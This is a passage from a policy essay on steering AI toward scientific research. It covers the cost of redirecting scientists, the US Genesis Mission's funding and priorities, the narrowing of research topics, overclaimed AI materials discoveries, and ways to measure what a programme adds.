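Scientists are expensive to move as well. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studied how biomedical researchers responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered grants on particular topics, and found that it takes a substantial amount of money to get a scientist to change direction even slightly. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes the abstract of an earlier draft, which put the cost of a small change at an extra $1 million a year, a fourfold increase in funding. The American Council on Science and Health,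 summarising a draft, also gives $1 million but calls it a 65% increase. These figures imply usual funding of about $330,000 and $1.5 million respectively, so the percentages are unreliable. The change was modest, such as switching from a vaccine for one virus to a vaccine for another using the same laboratory animal.

At that price, getting 20 scientists to change direction for four years would cost an extra $80 million. They might not stay, either, since the American Council on Science and Health reports that many researchers went back to their old interests when the grant ended.

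These are good arguments against some kinds of steering. No grant, prize or public cluster is likely to persuade a leading developer to give ecology 5% of its training compute for general-purpose models. That would take a law or a very large contract. It also makes little sense to try to turn hundreds of laboratory biologists into climate modellers.

But most worthwhile projects need far less money than the companies spend. Specialist weather models can be very cheap to train, and even the American centre of the Protein Data Bank runs on a few million dollars a year. The archive became so complete because of a condition that journals imposed on authors, which took hardly any money. Companies' need for revenue is also less of an obstacle than it seems. Google had its own reasons to build weather models once a European public body had provided the data, and AI companies have put a lot of work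 into mathematical proofs that earn them mostly prestige.

Myers's study also shows that funders can move scientists more cheaply by choosing people whose earlier work is close to the new topic. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) explains that this similarity mattered much more than money. Being among the 1% of scientists closest to the topic had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A funder that wants AI for forests should therefore look first for ecologists who already program and AI researchers who already work with satellite images. It can also fund doctoral students, who haven't yet built a career on something else.

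IFP recommends putting machine-learning engineers into scientific laboratories, so that nobody has to change fields completely. Twenty engineers at $300,000 a year each would cost $24 million over four years, less than a third of what it would cost to redirect 20 scientists. Redirecting scientists may still be worth the cost. Myers's published paper concludes that targeted grants may more than make up for their extra cost, because they attract more productive researchers. But his data come from American biomedicine in the 2000s, and nobody has measured the cost of moving an engineer from working on a coding agent to working on ecology. AI companies' salaries would probably make that cost higher than in biomedicine.

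### Matching the means to the obstacle

A means of steering works only if it removes whatever is holding the science back.

| Means | Obstacle it removes | Rough cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared archive | Data are scattered, locked up or missing | Millions of dollars a year to run, and much more to collect the data | Strong for proteins and weather |
| Blind contest | Nobody can tell which method works | About $205,000 a round in the camera example | Strong where a good archive exists |
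| Public benchmark | Developers don't measure the skill | $5 million each (Institute for Progress) | Plausible, but its effect is hard to separate from general progress |
| Grants | Willing scientists lack money or engineers | $50,000 to $2 million a project (Bezos Earth Fund) | Good for people already close to the topic; no results yet from the Bezos challenge |
| Recognition prize | Researchers overlook the topic | Varies | Topics grow afterwards, but they might have grown anyway |
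| Public compute | Scientists have data but no chips | $10,000 to $10 million a model | Clearly enough for specialist models; little evidence that it changes what scientists study |
| Promise to buy | The result has no customer | Nothing unless someone succeeds | Better for nearly finished products than for early research |
| Partnership with a company | Scientists lack AI engineers, and the company lacks data or laboratories | Staff time and access to records | Several successes, but the company can leave |

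A funder with a limited budget should usually pay for the data first, then the test, and offer compute or a reward only when teams are ready to use them. A contest on soil carbon would attract few serious entries until there were enough soil measurements to train on, and free chips would go unused for the same reason.

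## How steering can distort science, and how to notice

A funder can harm the science even when it chooses a worthwhile project and a sensible way to pay for it. Researchers follow money, so a large programme changes which questions they ask, how they work and what they leave undone. The US government's Genesis Mission is the largest attempt so far to steer AI toward science. It is a year old, and critics already accuse it of ignoring climate change and taking money from other research.

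### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. *Summaries of Participant Breakout Sessions* (2026), from the Department of Energy (DOE), quotes the order's aim of starting "a new age" of discovery with AI. DOE leads the effort through its 17 national laboratories and wants to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, which would take growth of about 7% a year.

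DOE is building a shared platform of scientific data, AI models, supercomputers and automated laboratories. The first awards, totaling $320 million, went mainly to the platform (insideHPC, *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science*, 2025). In February 2026, DOE published a list of 26 research challenges, and it then offered another $293 million to teams working on them.

The Department of Energy received more than 5,000 applications for Genesis Mission projects and selected 278, fewer than 6%, in July 2026. According to its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four. The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply. Most are far smaller, since a first-phase grant pays $500,000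 to $750,000 for nine months. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 larger projects worth $159 million and six small ones, all added in October. It gives the year's total as 297, one more than the two announcements add up to.

*U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, announced the $5 billion, the most quoted figure, to Congress in July. The money will come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, while total federal research funding is set to fall in 2027. The pledge therefore mostly redirects research budgets rather than adding $5 billion to them.

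Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that companies have promised a further $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and similar help. But both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for DOE's new AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft in November proposed about $468 million for work related to Genesis. Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who directs the mission, told Wilkinson that a lack of funding limits what the mission can do.

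Doubled productivity is hard to define. IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* supports the programme but recommends that DOE choose fewer goals and attach numbers to them, noting that the Manhattan Project had one goal while Genesis has 26. A few challenges already have numbers. For the electricity grid, the targets are decisions 20 to 100 times as fast and an improvement of at least 10% in cost and reliability. Most challenges have no such numbers, and gains as different as a cheaper grid and a discovery in particle physics can't be added into one measure of productivity. If DOE fell back on counting papers, AI agents could help it reach the target without adding much to scientific knowledge.

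### Whether DOE left climate out on purpose

The best-known complaint about the mission's subject matter comes from Emmanuel Jeannot, a computer scientist at the French research institute Inria. In *The Industrialization of Research* (2026), Jeannot writes that climate science is not among the mission's priorities, and that this is "not by accident".

The Department of Energy's official list, *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, supports the first half of the claim. It doesn't contain the words "climate" or "biodiversity". Eight of the 26 challenges concern nuclear weapons or nuclear security. The goal of another is to extract more oil, gas, methane and geothermal heat. Progress on nuclear power, fusion and the grid could reduce emissions, but the department's stated reasons for that work are cheaper energy and American competitiveness.

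The challenge closest to climate science is "Predicting U.S. Water for Energy", which aims to forecast water supplies weeks to years ahead. Such forecasts require a better understanding of clouds, so researchers have been able to win awards for studying them. The DOE Office of Science's *The Genesis Mission* (2026) lists 58 projects that its biological and environmental programme selected in July. Twenty-six belong to the water challenge, and 13 of those study clouds and turbulence. Since clouds are a weak point of climate models, this is useful climate research even though it is funded as work on water.

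The scientists are often the same people too. Staff who work on E3SM, DOE's computer model of the atmosphere, oceans and land, are contributing to 13 Genesis projects, according to its newsletter. One of these is building better starting conditions for the oceans and sea ice. Outside the modelling team, UConn researchers are using an award to simulate groundwater in the north-eastern United States, which they expect to help with underground carbon storage.

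The sums are small, though. If all 26 water projects received ordinary first-phase grants, they would cost between $13 million and $19.5 million in total. None of their titles mentions projecting the climate decades ahead. A model that predicts next summer's rivers doesn't have to work in a world 4°C warmer, where current AI emulators fail. Jeannot is right about the list but wrong to call climate science absent from the programme. Long-term projection, however, seems to be missing from both the list and the awards.

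The evidence that officials did this deliberately is circumstantial. Jeannot points to the administration's record of downgrading climate research and withdrawing from international commitments, but cites no instruction to leave climate off the list. In Carbon Brief's *Prof Ben Santer*, the climate scientist accuses the same administration of "a systematic attempt to dismantle climate science". Politics seems a more likely reason for the missing word than the way DOE compiled the list. IFP says that DOE drew most of the challenges from existing projects at its laboratories, whose main work is energy and nuclear weapons. But those laboratories have modelled the climate for decades, so a list based on existing work could easily have included it.

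Anyone checking a programme for political bias should therefore read the awards as well as the priorities. Climate modellers can still get money, but only if they promise water forecasts, which may gradually change what they study. Biodiversity researchers don't have even this option, because the biology projects mostly deal with enzymes, microbes and engineered plants.

### Whether other research paid for it

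When DOE reorganised its science offices in late 2025, Cho reported fears that the Office of Science, with a budget of $8.2 billion a year, would be left with only the work that didn't fit the new priorities. By spring 2026, reports suggested this had begun. Granted AI's *DOE’s AI Genesis Mission Shifts Funds From Traditional Grants* said nuclear physics grants had fallen 18% that year, to $196 million, and attributed the fall to Genesis. On the same company's site, Almeida (2026) described cuts of roughly a third to nuclear physics budgets, but added that Congress had kept the office's total fairly steady. An 18% fall to $196 million is a loss of about $43 million, while a fall of a third to the same level would be a loss of about $98 million. The two accounts may refer to different budgets, but the site sells help with grant applications, and neither figure is reliable enough to use.

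In an interview published on November 20, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

According to IFP, most of the roughly $613 million for the first two rounds came from DOE's regular appropriations or from funds that the laboratories control. A 2025 tax and spending law provided $265 million for AI in science and nuclear security. Even if all of that went into these two rounds, about $350 million had to come from ordinary budgets.

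This doesn't prove that Genesis took money from other research. Some of the $350 million may have gone to AI projects that DOE already supported and then renamed. In that case nobody lost a grant, but Genesis also added less than it appears to. If the money paid for new projects out of a flat budget, DOE must have spent less on something else. DOE could settle this by publishing, for each field, what it spent on grants outside Genesis before and after the programme began, along with the amounts Congress approved.

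### Who chooses the questions

Jeannot's wider worry is agenda capture, in which a small group gains control over which questions a field's scientists study. Governments change their priorities every few years, but the supercomputers and laboratories they build last much longer. Companies that supply the technology prefer problems that are profitable and easy to compute. Research outside the programme then becomes slower, less visible and harder to fund, even though nobody has banned it.

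The United States offers some evidence of both pressures. Two of the 26 challenges are about better data centres and better microchips, including chips for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker NVIDIA have all signed agreements with DOE. These agreements don't show that the companies chose the challenges, because the government wanted more data centres anyway. Political influence is easier to see. Kovac reports on a proposed rule that would let political appointees, instead of scientific reviewers, choose which research proposals receive federal money. Thousands of scientists objected. Kratsios defended the change, saying that too few applicants were proposing groundbreaking ideas and that National Science Foundation awards would still depend on merit.

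The reply is that elected governments are entitled to decide what public money is for, and that a published list of priorities is more open than most corporate research plans. The programme is also smaller than Jeannot suggests. He writes of tens of billions of dollars, but the agencies and companies have so far promised about $7.5 billion. DOE's first two funding rounds came to less than a tenth of one year's budget for the Office of Science, so a physicist or ecologist with no interest in Genesis can still apply for other funding. Capture becomes a serious danger when that other funding shrinks as well, which is why the dispute over diverted money matters.

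### A narrower range of topics

Even a programme with no political agenda can narrow a science by making some questions easier to study than others. The best evidence comes from a study that Qianyue Hao, James Evans and colleagues published in Nature in January 2026. It covered 41 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers used a language model to identify the papers that had used AI, and checked its choices against those of human experts.

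Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as others, received nearly five times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects more than a year earlier. To measure the range of topics, the researchers placed each paper on a kind of map, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and compared how widely samples of papers with and without AI were spread. The AI papers covered a range about 4.6% smaller. Scientists also engaged 22% less with one another's work, which suggests that many were building separately on the same popular results.

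Using AI looks like an excellent career move for an individual scientist, and this may be how the narrowing happens. Each scientist has good reason to choose questions with plenty of data over poorly measured ones, so together they crowd into the same areas.

The result is weaker as evidence that AI causes these patterns. Ambitious scientists in well-funded laboratories probably take up new tools first, and they would have published more anyway. The 4.6% drop is also modest. If AI users publish three times as many papers, science may still cover more topics overall, even though each batch of AI papers is slightly more concentrated. Most of the study period came before chatbots, so the study offers little evidence about general-purpose agents, which might lead people into unfamiliar fields or make everyone's ideas more alike. A funder can measure the spread of topics in the same way to check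 whether its own programme is narrowing a science, rather than assume that it will.

### Working to the tool

*A Quest for AI Knowledge* (2025), a theoretical paper by the economist Joshua Gans, models how scientists choose questions when they have AI. In the model, AI is good at filling gaps between things people already know. A scientist chooses how far from existing knowledge to add a new piece, based partly on how much the AI will then be able to work out.

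As a simplified example, suppose AI can fill any gap in knowledge up to ten steps wide. A discovery three steps beyond what is known lets AI fill in only three steps, while one ten steps away lets it fill in all ten. AI can't fill the gap left by a discovery 15 steps away, so the scientist stops at ten, even if the most important question lies at 15.

This model is more optimistic than the usual complaint that scientists choose questions to suit their tools. Without AI, scientists might have moved only three steps at a time, because small additions are safer. Gans finds conditions in which AI encourages them to take on bolder and more valuable projects. But they still choose questions to suit what AI can do, and a field where it can fill only very small gaps benefits little.

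Nobody has tested the model on real scientists. One small example of the problem is the physicist whose toolkit gave correct but uninteresting results until he consulted specialists.

Genesis pays for research that uses AI, so it could encourage the same habit. An ecologist who mainly needs three more summers of counts may have to invent a role for an AI agent to get funding. DOE could avoid this by letting applicants spend most of a grant on measurements. Gil seems to recognise part of the need, since he told Wilkinson that getting existing datasets ready for AI still takes a huge amount of effort.

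### Two million crystals

A programme can also produce impressive numbers that don't mean much. In 2023 Google DeepMind said the 2.2 million crystals predicted by its GNoME model, including the 380,000 it rated as stable, were equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge.

Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, published an assessment of part of the list in 2024. They found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds, and others contained radioactive elements too scarce to be of much use. They also objected to calling the predictions materials, since a material is normally something people can use.

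DeepMind's best reply was that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. This is good evidence that the model can identify stable crystals, but weaker evidence of discovery, because those laboratories had found the crystals without its help. The 736 are also only about 0.2% of the 380,000 predicted structures.

A-Lab, the automated laboratory in California, had a related problem. In its first report, the team said it had made 41 new materials, but Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the data and concluded in 2024 that none was new. In many known compounds, two elements share the same positions in the crystal at random. Software that assigns every atom a fixed place can mistake such a compound for a new, ordered one.

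GNoME's list can still save time, even if most of it is dull, as long as it contains a few excellent candidates and chemists have a way to find them. But trying each of the 380,000 materials once would take about 50 years at A-Lab's pace of 21 experiments a day. Laboratories already report growing backlogs of untested hypotheses, and a longer list doesn't reduce them. A funder should therefore pay for materials that someone has made and found useful, or for a better way to choose among predictions, and treat the number of predictions as a burden on laboratories.

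### Errors that the checkers share

Science catches mistakes because people with different training and equipment check one another's work. Jeannot warns that the risk of missing mistakes grows with automation. If one AI model proposes a hypothesis, analyses the data and reviews the paper, the same blind spot can affect every stage.

If each reviewer misses 10% of serious errors, two independent reviewers will both miss only 1% (0.1 × 0.1). Two copies of one model may miss nearly the same errors, so close to 10% could get through. If developers then train the next model on the published results, it may learn the mistakes as facts.

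Jeannot argues this but gives no measurements, and human reviewers also share blind spots. Some precautions are fairly cheap. A programme can have a different model check the analysis, withhold some raw data from the agents, and pay an outside laboratory to repeat a random sample of the results. Repeating the experiments matters most, because their results don't depend on what either model learned in training.

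### Discoveries nobody planned

Nobody's research plan included penicillin, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, or the bacterium that causes most stomach ulcers. Jeannot uses such cases to argue that science needs thousands of people following their own curiosity, including some who seem to be working on the wrong thing. IFP similarly traces advances such as AlphaFold and the gene-editing method CRISPR partly to small, early DOE investments, and it advises the department to keep funding ideas that come from scientists themselves.

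These success stories are one-sided, and planned work produces surprises too. Two researchers at Bell Labs discovered radiation from the early universe with an antenna the company had built for satellite communications. A large AI programme might also produce accidental discoveries, if its scientists have time to follow up odd results.

Nine months is not much time for that, and a team that has to show a working system by spring will probably ignore a strange reading. Nobody can measure the discoveries a programme prevented, so the practical protection is a rule made in advance. A funder could leave a fifth of its budget open to any question in the field, without requiring AI, and let teams change direction without reapplying.

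### Leaving things alone also steers

Science gets distorted even without deliberate steering. AI companies already favour work that sells well or is easy to check, and scientists prefer questions with plenty of data. The narrowing that Hao and his colleagues measured took place mostly without any programme like Genesis, so funders can't avoid all of the distortion by doing nothing.

A climate or biodiversity programme could even widen the range of topics researchers study. If everyone works on satellite images because they are free, paying for soil measurements draws some researchers away. Choosing subjects that the market neglects is a reasonable correction, provided the science is ready to use the effort.

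But this reply doesn't justify every programme. Companies and universities make many separate choices, so one of them may support a question that the others overlook. A single national programme can lead hundreds of laboratories into the same mistake. It can also change direction after an election, leaving doctoral students halfway through projects that are no longer a priority. It makes sense to compare a proposed programme with what would happen without it. Several funders with different priorities will usually do less damage than one large one, even if they waste some money on overlapping work.

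### Signs of trouble

A funder can watch for most of these problems using figures it already has or could collect cheaply. Each figure needs something to compare it with.

| Sign of trouble | Figure that would show it | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Topics are narrowing | Spread of topics in equal-sized samples of funded papers | The same scientists' earlier papers, and those of rejected applicants |
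| Scientists are choosing questions to suit the tool | Share of projects whose question specialists rate as important without knowing the method | Ordinary grants in the same field |
| Output is growing but value isn't | Share of predictions that outsiders have tested, and share of those that held up | The field's usual rate before the programme |
| Other research is paying | Spending on grants outside the programme, by field | Earlier years, and the amounts that the legislature approved |
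| Old work has a new name | Share of projects that already had funding from the same agency | The share that the agency reported as new |
| Politicians or suppliers are choosing the topics | Share of awards that differ from the reviewers' ranking | The same funder's earlier programmes |
| AI systems are repeating one another's mistakes | Share of randomly chosen results that an outside laboratory could reproduce | Results from teams that used less AI |
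| Nobody can follow a surprise | Share of the budget open to any question | The share before the programme began |

The budget figures and the reviewers' rankings are available within a year, early enough to change course. The range of topics takes two or three years to show up in papers, and laboratory tests may take longer. Before the first grant, the funder should say which results would make it stop expanding the programme, because otherwise it will be tempted to explain away bad figures.

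Some of these figures can mislead on their own. A programme meant to solve one problem is supposed to concentrate on a few topics, so a narrower spread matters only if the wider field is narrowing too. Reviewers can be conservative, and a funder may sometimes have good reason to overrule them. It makes sense to ask questions about a single bad figure and to pause if there are several at once.

### What the money added

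Even a programme with none of these problems may achieve little that wouldn't have happened anyway. Success stories can't show additionality, the part of a result that the programme caused. A team with a Genesis grant may build an excellent cloud model in 2027, but AI is improving so fast that the same team might have built it with ordinary funding.

The most useful comparison is between applicants who narrowly succeeded and those who narrowly failed. Reviewers score each proposal, and proposals just above and just below the cut-off are usually about equally good. Both groups also have access to the same improving AI models, so general progress in AI doesn't distort the comparison.

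Suppose a funder spends three years following 100 teams just above the funding line and 100 just below it. Sixty of the funded teams produce a tool that other scientists use, but so do 45 of the unfunded teams, so the grants led to an estimated 15 additional tools, not 60. If each grant was $625,000, the 100 grants cost $62.5 million, or about $4.2 million per additional tool. Dividing by all 60 tools would give a misleading figure of about $1 million. With groups of this size, chance alone means the true number of additional tools could plausibly be anywhere from one to 29.

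The method can make a programme look better than it is, because winners may hire people away from the losing teams. Funders also choose for reasons besides the score, such as spreading grants across the country. Drawing lots among proposals that reviewers can't separate would give a cleaner comparison and be no less fair to the applicants.

To tell whether the programme changed a whole field, a funder needs to compare that field with a similar one it didn't support, because near-misses can't show this. If useful results in cloud physics rise from 40 to 70 a year while those in the comparison field rise from 40 to 60, the programme added about ten of the 30 extra results.

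The funder then has to subtract the results of any research the grants displaced. If the money for the 100 grants came from ordinary research that would have produced ten equally useful tools, the net gain falls from 15 tools to five.

DOE is well placed to do this because it has the reviewers' scores for more than 5,000 applications and had to turn down nearly all of them. The first nine-month grants should end in 2027. The department could choose its comparison group now, before anyone knows which projects worked.
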